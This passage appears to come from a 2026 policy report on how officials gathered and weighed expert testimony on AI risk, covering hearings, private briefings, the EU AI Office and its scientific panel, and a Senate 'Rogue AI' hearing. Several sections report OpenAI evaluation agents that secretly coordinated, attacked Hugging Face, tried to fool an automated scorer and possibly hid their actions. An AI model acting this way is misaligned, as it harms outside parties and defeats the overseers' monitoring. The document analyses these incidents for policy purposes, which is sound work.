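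Politicians also have a reason to perform when they have an audience. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which single safeguard they would resist hardest, and why. The question was shrewd because a straight answer would have shown the Council where a rule would change a company's behaviour. The press release from NYC Public Advocate (2026) quotes the question at length but includes none of the answers.

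### What the oath added

The oath did little to make the company witnesses informative. Dugan described an exchange about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, and pointed to the company's policies against retaliation. All of this may well have been true, but the Council learned nothing about the firings from it. A company can protect itself without lying by sending a witness who doesn't know the answer. To learn more, the Council would have had to summon whoever made the decision or demand the records.

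According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), Menin grew frustrated at how seldom she got a direct answer, for example on who is legally liable when an AI model causes serious financial harm or death. None of the four witnesses would put a number on the risk of catastrophe either, which a sworn witness can decline to do without lying.

EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York sobre los riesgos* reported that she also asked the four, under oath, to commit to holding back any model that failed an internal or outside test. An oath is poorly suited to this because it applies only to what a witness believes or intends that day. A company can change its policy the following week without the witness having lied. The Council can, however, get a public statement that will embarrass the company if it changes course.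 Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. That statement is unenforceable, but journalists can quote it when OpenAI announces its next model.

Such statements are only useful if people can find them. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) offers a searchable transcript, timestamps for all 830 speaking turns, and 45 documents that were before the Council. BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director testified at the hearing, advises readers to check the video before they quote. Congress also prints an official record of its hearings, but slowly. The record of a September 2025 hearing held by the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness (2026) has a typesetting date five months after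 the hearing. Historians can still use a record that late, but it is not much help to officials who need to check an answer within days.

The oath was evidence that the former employees believed what they said, but it did not make their forecasts more accurate. Coxon told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. The gap between these figures suggests that they depend heavily on personal judgement.

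An oath can add more weight to the witnesses' claims about things they saw. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner described sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and said that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reading them. Google has the records to refute this if it is untrue. Turner had already published the story in July, though, so the hearing added little beyond putting it under oath. Kokotajlo said that the companies' ability to detect misaligned AI was poor and getting worse, but he left OpenAI in 2024, so he couldn't have watched it get worse from the inside.

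SpaceX's eventual appearance is the most useful test of whether compulsion and publicity produce reliable testimony. On 16 October Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles the company's relations with governments, appeared by video before the Council's technology committee and described the company as focused on safety. Devin Kim, one of the first employees of SpaceXAI, told the same committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Castillo Madrid avoided commenting on Kim's dismissal. Menin then said she had tested Grok herself and found that it would make sexualised images with her face within seconds. She called the company's testimony not credible, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*.

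Menin was promoting a set of AI bills and Kim may have had a grievance, so neither was a neutral judge. But other people could repeat Menin's test, which makes it better evidence than anyone's word. SpaceX's testimony was unreliable in the way much corporate testimony is. "Focused on safety" is too vague to prove false, even for a company whose product makes such images. The Council learned something because it had a second witness from inside the company and a product it could test. Officials looking into the break-in at Hugging Face couldn't repeat it themselves, so they would depend much more on logs and people who had read them.

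An oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If a committee had sworn in Sam Altman in late July, he could have repeated, in good faith, OpenAI's mistaken first account of the break-in.

### Behind closed doors

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who has proposed a law to pause AI development, invited his colleagues to a private briefing the day after Coxon's resignation. In his letter, he promised a serious discussion with leading experts, according to Axios. The session took place at the Capitol on 16 September and was due to last an hour. Sanders did not need any committee chair's agreement, since a briefing requires only a room, guests and willing colleagues.

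His guests were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. Cotra probably knew more about the break-in than anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face. But all three were already alarmed about AI, and none was likely to argue the other side. In New York, the companies at least had their own panel.

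Sanders invited senators from both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which drew on NBC News reporting. Some House members also attended. As usual with a closed briefing, the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters afterward.

NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Hinton told lawmakers Congress had "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place, because AI had begun to design better AI. Warren said these were the last minutes in which to gain real control over AI agents. Kennedy described the danger that AI might stop being a tool and become something like an independent species. He had been more relaxed in 2023. After an earlier closed briefing that year, he was hesitant to pass any law on AI but said he had an open mind, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits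 of AI*. An hour with Hinton may have contributed to the change, but so may three years of progress in AI and a summer of incidents.

A few hours later Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill that would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into advanced models. He argued that acting before Congress understood the technology could kill innovation. If Kennedy was the only Republican senator at the briefing, Paul had not heard the experts. A voluntary private session tends to attract people who already take its subject seriously, and it can easily fail to reach a senator whose objection is enough to block a bill.

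The lack of a record also made errors in coverage of the briefing hard to trace. NDTV Profit reported that the agents had tried to erase their tracks to hide from human supervisors, but METR had found that they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. HuffPost Greece reported that Hinton asked the Senate to pass the shutdown bill, a request only a senator can make. Reporters make mistakes about public hearings too, but readers can correct those from the video. After this briefing, nobody outside could tell whether an error came from a speaker or from the retelling, even though Cotra was there and could have stated the METR finding plainly.

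Privacy probably did little to make the experts more candid. Hinton has warned of these dangers publicly since he left Google in 2023. At a livestreamed panel that Sanders held in April, Tegmark had already said that the risk of civilisational collapse was probably a lot higher than 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). It seems unlikely that he was holding much back. Cotra is the most likely exception, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but the same restriction would presumably apply in a private meeting.

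Meeting in private therefore doesn't give officials access to secrets. For that they need a classified briefing, where government officials can show material they can't legally publish. In July 2023 defence, intelligence and White House officials gave one on AI to about 70 senators. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a candid wake-up call, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Schumer had helped to arrange it, and nobody without a clearance can judge whether his description was fair. Senators also can't repeat classified facts when they argue for a bill, and outside researchers can't correct mistakes in them. A classified session is worth these drawbacks when senators need to learn, for example, what an intelligence agency knows about Chinese models. But most of the evidence on the break-in belonged to companies,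 and a security clearance doesn't give a senator the right to see OpenAI's logs.

The Senate's most ambitious attempt to use privacy came later in 2023. Schumer and three colleagues, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups. The senators moderated, and they invited all other senators and relevant staff to watch. They wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts would challenge each other. The first forum was a private meeting of prominent technology executives. Elon Musk afterwards called it "a very civilized discussion", according to the Associated Press article *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*.

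Afterwards the group published the attendees' names and written statements. The group met this way so that experts could challenge one another, but outsiders can read what each expert had prepared without being able to tell how well it held up to those challenges.

The forums led to a 31-page roadmap that mostly encourages Senate committees to consider possible measures. For example, the senators suggested that committees explore "if and when" it might be necessary to require explanations of AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, a figure they took from an earlier national commission's report. The senators may well have learned a good deal from the forums, but if the discussion was as frank as they had hoped, the roadmap includes little of what made it so.

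Privacy affected who was willing to attend. Huang declined the public hearing in June but then attended a private dinner with Republican senators, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). He had also held a closed meeting with Senate Republicans the previous December. Warren is one of his fiercest critics, and her statement suggests that he may have been lobbying against limits on chip sales to China, though she could not know this from outside. Whatever he discussed, his choices show that a closed session can attract a powerful person who would refuse a public one. The drawback is that no opponent is there to dispute what that person says.

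People with jobs to lose have a better reason to want privacy. The researchers who testified in New York had all left the companies they criticised. Chen reported that Menin also invited current staff to come forward, "either on the record or confidentially". An engineer who still works on a model may know things that a policy director or a famous professor doesn't, and may never mention them in public. Officials would probably learn more from a private conversation with that engineer than from an hour with experts who repeat what they say on television.

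### Roundtables and the Security Council

A roundtable is a less formal meeting where members and invited guests talk without sworn testimony. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held one on AI and American power with executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. The break-in at Hugging Face was still three months away, but Anthropic had recently announced that its Mythos model was so good at defeating cybersecurity that only selected customers could use it, and several members were worried.

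At this public meeting, members of both parties admitted to fears about AI in front of reporters, which is evidence against the theory that politicians need privacy to be frank. The Associated Press noted that every lawmaker there voiced such anxieties. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place. Another Democrat, Dave Min, feared a revolution if members didn't prepare for the effects on their districts. Perhaps it is easier to be frank when no vote will follow. Still, privacy didn't draw much Republican interest to Sanders's meeting, which only one Republican senator attended.

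The guests also disagreed with each other more than Sanders's guests had. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't expect AI to kill anyone in the room but wanted the government to pay for serious safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor, reminded members that voters had trusted them, not the companies, to provide protection.

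The format's weakness was its lack of focus. Members asked about pornographic deepfakes, the climate, civil servants who paste sensitive data into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how a district could attract AI firms. A meeting like this works well for learning what worries legislators but poorly for establishing what happened in a particular incident.

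The UN Security Council is far more formal, but it isn't designed for questioning experts either. Outsiders have no right to speak there, though Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite people it considers competent to supply information. These speakers swear no oath, and governments mostly respond with their own prepared statements.

France convened the UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told the Council people could lose control of the future to AI, and that Dario Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke, so the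 Council heard from both the victim of the break-in and the company responsible.

The two chief executives were as alarming here as any witness at a closed session. Giving general warnings in public seems to do them little harm. Companies guard more specific facts, such as why OpenAI fired particular researchers, and no diplomat was in a position to press for those.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were admitting in their warnings that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and he agreed. He promised that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. An admission against one's interest usually deserves extra weight, but David Sacks and others suspected that the companies wanted rules to hold back newer rivals.

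Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. He was arguing against a particular remedy, which left open whether Altman and Amodei were right about the danger. Better testimony probably would not have changed the American reply, because Trump had announced the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

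## How regulators receive urgent expert warnings

In 2026, Congress could not restrict an AI company without passing a law, but some officials already had powers over AI developers, banks or government computer networks. They still had to learn of a danger in time and find out whether it was real.

Warnings have reached regulators in different ways. The European Union has a standing panel of scientists who can issue warnings without being asked. In April the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to a meeting about a single AI model. Later in the year Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, before telling the public.

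### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine these companies took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

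The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The announcement came five weeks before OpenAI's agents began asking each other for help. A standing panel means officials don't have to find experts during a crisis, but this one took almost a year to set up.

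Members of the European Commission's scientific panel on AI serve for two years and can be reappointed. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries. Most members work at universities, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who testified to the US Senate in 2023, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair.

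The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the EU's scientific panel on AI from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to bias them, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. It can dismiss a member who breaks these rules. A congressional committee, by contrast, can choose only company executives as its witnesses.

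These rules still allow ties to the industry. They cover only a member's own contracts during the term, so former company staff can join. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models with their developers' permission. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of many of the experts who have had inside access to frontier models. But an evaluator on the panel may feel the same pressure as METR did to be tactful towards companies.

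### From a suspicion to a recall

If a panel member had read METR's report in August and suspected that the same models could attack European companies, that member could have started drafting a warning at once, without a request from the Commission. If at least three members had wanted to question outsiders first, they could have asked the chair to arrange a hearing. The Commission would then have had to publish who took part and what they concluded.

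The formal warning is called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces that part of the Act, the panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

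METR's account of the break-in would probably have met this standard, but Jacob Coxon's resignation post probably would not have, because it did not describe a risk from a particular model.

At least 31 of the 60 members would then have to vote for the alert. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. It can ask for more information first, which delays the start of the two weeks. Before using its powers, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

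The mildest of these powers is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for its safety documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose, set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The company remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it.

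A request under Article 91 is better than an oath for getting facts out of a company. It is addressed to the company as a whole, so one employee's ignorance, like that of OpenAI's witness in New York, doesn't excuse the company from answering.

The panel can also ask the Commission to send such a request. The rapporteur, the member the Commission has put in charge of a task, needs the backing of at least 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur and the colleagues assigned to the task, normally two, may see the reply, and they must keep it confidential. An alert needs 31 votes, but under this rule perhaps only three of the people voting will have read the company's documents.

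If documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers these evaluations, which can check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry them out. It can also request access to the model and its source code, so officials no longer have to rely on the developer's description of what the model can do.

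The strongest power is the European Commission's, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act uses the word "request", though people often describe this as a power to order a recall. A developer would still find it hard to refuse, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a rich company could in principle keep its model on the market and fight the fine in court, which makes the procedure slower and less certain than the urgent order Italy's data protection authority used against ChatGPT in 2023.

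The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order or wait for an alert. It can request information whenever it needs to check compliance. An alert adds a deadline, which the Speaker of the House didn't have when members asked him for hearings. The AI Office can turn the panel down, but it must make a decision to do so. It doesn't have to explain that decision, though it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents.

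### What the AI Office asked

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore didn't need the panel to tell it about the break-in. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

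The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, which the European Commission has called "a first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be slightly too late. Mondaq may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote that weekend.

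The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outside safety advice, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every developer had received these questions, because some had already been in close contact with her officials. She didn't name the recipients.

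Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests of some kind. Euractiv and Mondaq both connect that figure to a separate set of questions about copyright and training data, so it may overstate the response to the summer's incidents. The safety questions went to a smaller group and dealt with general practice. The answers could show whether a company had sensible procedures, but not why those procedures had failed in July.

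More specific questions came after the panel became involved. Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, twelve weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she told the experts about incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The panel also discussed the prospect of self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing.

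Members of the AI Act scientific panel then contributed questions to new requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies were legally obliged to answer. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, and say whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Experts at congressional hearings in Washington can suggest what a committee should ask a company, but few have had this kind of influence.

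Accounts differ on when the questions went out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places them in October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the AI Office had sent further questions "last Friday" (6 November). There may have been two rounds.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen also explained why the reports that companies must file weren't enough. The Commission had received them but still lacked an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is of little use if the company hasn't noticed them, which was the case with OpenAI at first in July.

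The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and began planning its work on cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control and biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The Commission mentioned no qualified alert in its account of the meeting and had not announced one by early December. Members may have seen little point in sending one when the AI Office was already investigating and had asked for their help. An alert would matter more if the AI Office were ignoring a danger, but nobody has yet tested the procedure in that situation.

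Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing their replies. A formal case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents had attacked outsiders during tests. The Commission might instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks during their internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

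A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This is a reasonable way to treat a model that is attacking real companies, but the courts may not read the Act that way. If they don't, the AI Office might have no power over a model until its release, even if the panel correctly identifies it as dangerous. Bloomberg also reports that a case could increase tension with Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

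The AI Office is also understaffed. Virkkunen said in the spring that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In a study, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The panel can supply expertise that the staff lack, but most of its members have other jobs, and the staff still have to read the companies' replies and build a case.

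### The Mythos meeting

When Anthropic released Mythos to selected customers in the second week of April 2026, it said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The model had already found thousands of previously unnoticed flaws, some of them decades old.

Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of major US banks to an urgent private meeting in Washington. According to Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026), all the banks were systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system.

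At least some of the officials' information came from the developer, Anthropic, which had briefed them on what the model could do in attack and defence, according to Hindustan Times' *What happened at Bessent-Powell talks?*, a summary of reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and The Guardian. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks understood the threat and were strengthening their defences. The reports don't suggest that they set a deadline or required particular steps, so this was a warning rather than an emergency measure. Still, bank chiefs have good reason to listen, because the Federal Reserve supervises large banks and can penalise them for poor risk management.

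Bessent and Powell had considerable power over the banks but little over Anthropic, so they spoke to the banks, as potential victims. That was sensible, because a bank can repair its software whether or not anyone restricts the model, and other developers would probably build similar models soon. But small banks and hospitals, which use the same operating systems and browsers, weren't invited.

The meeting came together quickly because two officials could invite the banks without a vote or a committee chair's permission, and the banks' leaders had good reason to attend. However, the officials had little time to check what Anthropic had told them. The company had an interest in being believed, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive to customers and investors, though holding it back also cost Anthropic sales. Its claim was at least easier to check than a forecast about AI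 in ten years, because the makers of an operating system can confirm whether a reported flaw exists.

European officials had more trouble getting information about Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer the agency access to the model. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

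The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* pointed out that European regulators depended on such offers. In response to criticism over Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office's powers would begin in August and that it could then insist on access if necessary. Until then, Anthropic could refuse an urgent invitation from Brussels with few consequences, whereas an American bank would have been unlikely to tell the Treasury secretary that it needed more notice.

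### The cryptography disclosure

Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI warned the US government about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic algorithms that much of the internet's security depends on. These algorithms are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to break. Each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

On 2 December, before the public had an explanation, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

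The companies published their own announcement, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), on 5 December. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

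The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The NSA reportedly made a request, not an order, so this too fell short of an emergency measure.

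The NSA was unusually well qualified to receive this warning. It employs many mathematicians, and anyone with the method and enough skill can check a weakness in an algorithm, whatever they think of the company that found it. In that respect, the British confirmation is stronger evidence than anything the Treasury had in April. It isn't fully independent, because the British agency learned of the discovery from the Americans, but that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct.

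The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes, and a weakness that other countries don't know about could help it do so. Limiting the research to a small team would keep dangerous methods away from criminals, but it would also leave the NSA with knowledge that few others had. The agency was therefore not a neutral judge of how much to publish, though that doesn't make its request wrong.

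Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure but warned against assuming that such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' account supports her warning. Two rivals had found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory might do the same and not tell anyone.

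Secrecy also made it hard for everyone else to judge the danger. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Outside cryptographers could have told people which systems to worry about if they had known which algorithms were affected. But naming the algorithms would also have shown attackers where to look, so the companies had good reason not to name them at least until the most exposed networks had switched.

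### How the routes compare

| | EU scientific panel | Mythos meeting | Cryptography disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Special meeting twelve weeks after news of the break-in | Within days of the model's launch | Government informed before the public |
| Independence | Members can't work for AI providers | Officials relied at least partly on Anthropic's briefing | British agency confirmed the discovery after a US briefing |
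| Openness | Members and their interests are public, but company replies are not | Private meeting, known through the press | Public statement without algorithms or methods |
| Dependence on the developer | Incident reports and mandatory replies, with some cases learned from the press | High, though software makers could check the flaws | High for the discovery, low for checking it |

The EU panel looks slow compared with the others, but its rules were only partly responsible. Members could have started drafting an alert as soon as METR published its report on 26 August, and a complete alert would have required the AI Office to decide within two weeks. Getting 31 experts in dozens of countries to agree might have taken more than two weeks, but they could probably still have done it before October.

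The American officials were quicker mainly because the developers came to them. Anthropic described Mythos to them, and both companies voluntarily reported the cryptographic weaknesses. A government that depends on voluntary warnings may hear nothing from a company that doesn't want to give them. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it may later need to restrict.

The EU's system depends less on goodwill because it combines a duty to report with fines for misleading answers and a power to test the model. Its weakness is that officials must know enough to ask the right question. In August the AI Office asked companies about their general practices, and asked for a full list of escapes only after consulting the panel.

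The NSA and the EU panel both have experts who can judge a technical claim, but they answer to different people. The NSA works for one government, largely in secret. The panel's members must publish their interests, and outsiders can find out who advised the Commission, even if they can't read what OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission.

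## How officials weigh incidents, tests and forecasts

The National Security Agency employs people who can check a claimed weakness in an encryption algorithm. A senator who hears that people may lose control of AI has no such staff and must judge the claim from the evidence witnesses present. In 2026 that evidence included a real incident, laboratory tests, personal estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, and reports in which large groups of scientists summarise the research. Officials often heard several of these kinds of evidence in one afternoon, sometimes from one person. A witness with excellent evidence about what happened in July could have very little to support a forecast about 2028.

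### The Senate hearing on "rogue AI"

On 30 September, Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee publicly questioned sworn witnesses about the break-in at Hugging Face. House Democrats had asked the House Speaker to arrange a similar hearing. The Senate hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026).

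Five people testified. Chris Painter is president of METR, which had investigated the break-in, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research group, the AI Futures Project. Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette works for Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers. No government staff testified, though they are usually the largest group of witnesses at congressional hearings. Hawley had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

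Painter described what METR had found in OpenAI's records. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that he also said agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because people can't follow so much activity in detail. Hobbhahn warned that models were improving faster than researchers' means of monitoring them. Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Ohm explained that criminal laws on hacking usually require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when the hacker is software.

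The senators mostly asked what to do. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their agents cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." He had announced a bill to require this the day before, so the testimony can't have persuaded him to write it. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks. That is a sensible way to treat a mixed set of claims, because attacks by agents had already happened and a senator can want to deter them without having a view on extinction.

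Two other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, were mainly worried about falling behind China, as was Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, who said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego of Arizona, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate freely. He may be right, but the subcommittee had not invited a specialist on Chinese AI policy, so the senators had little more than each other's opinions on the argument most likely to stop Congress from acting. The hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

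### What an incident can prove

An incident is the best evidence that something is possible. Before July, a senator could reasonably doubt that AI agents would cooperate in secret and attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. After METR's investigation, the remaining doubts were about why the agents had done it and how often it would happen again.

The break-in is much weaker evidence on the second question, how often such attacks occur. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By that count, about 12% of them used the message board and about 7% joined the attack. The agents ran on a few related models and read one another's messages, so one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, and the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to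 700 separate ones. OpenAI had also loosened the agents' safeguards and given them tasks about breaking into software. For both reasons, a senator shouldn't conclude that any given agent has a 7% chance of attacking someone.

Officials don't know how many other events there have been either. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies never make many incidents public. Kokotajlo told him there had been several rogue swarms and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one. The known cases are the ones somebody noticed and disclosed, so they are a poor sample of all incidents.

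An incident can also have more than one explanation. On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists set up by the General Assembly, published a brief on the break-in. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offered a default interpretation, that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It also raised a graver possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Both may be true. An official who accepts only the first will want better-isolated test computers, which won't help much if agents trained this way learn to plan around the isolation. How much each cause contributed can't be determined from the break-in alone. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same agents behind proper security,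 or differently trained agents behind the same poor security.

Gaudette's main example involved a different danger, in which the AI did what its criminal user wanted. An attacker trying to damage a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used an AI system that directed the attacker to the network controlling the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The hearing's title covered both this attack and the conduct of OpenAI's agents, though the two call for different remedies. Better passwords would hinder either kind of attacker for a while, but a rule about who may use a model would do nothing about a model that its own developer can't control.

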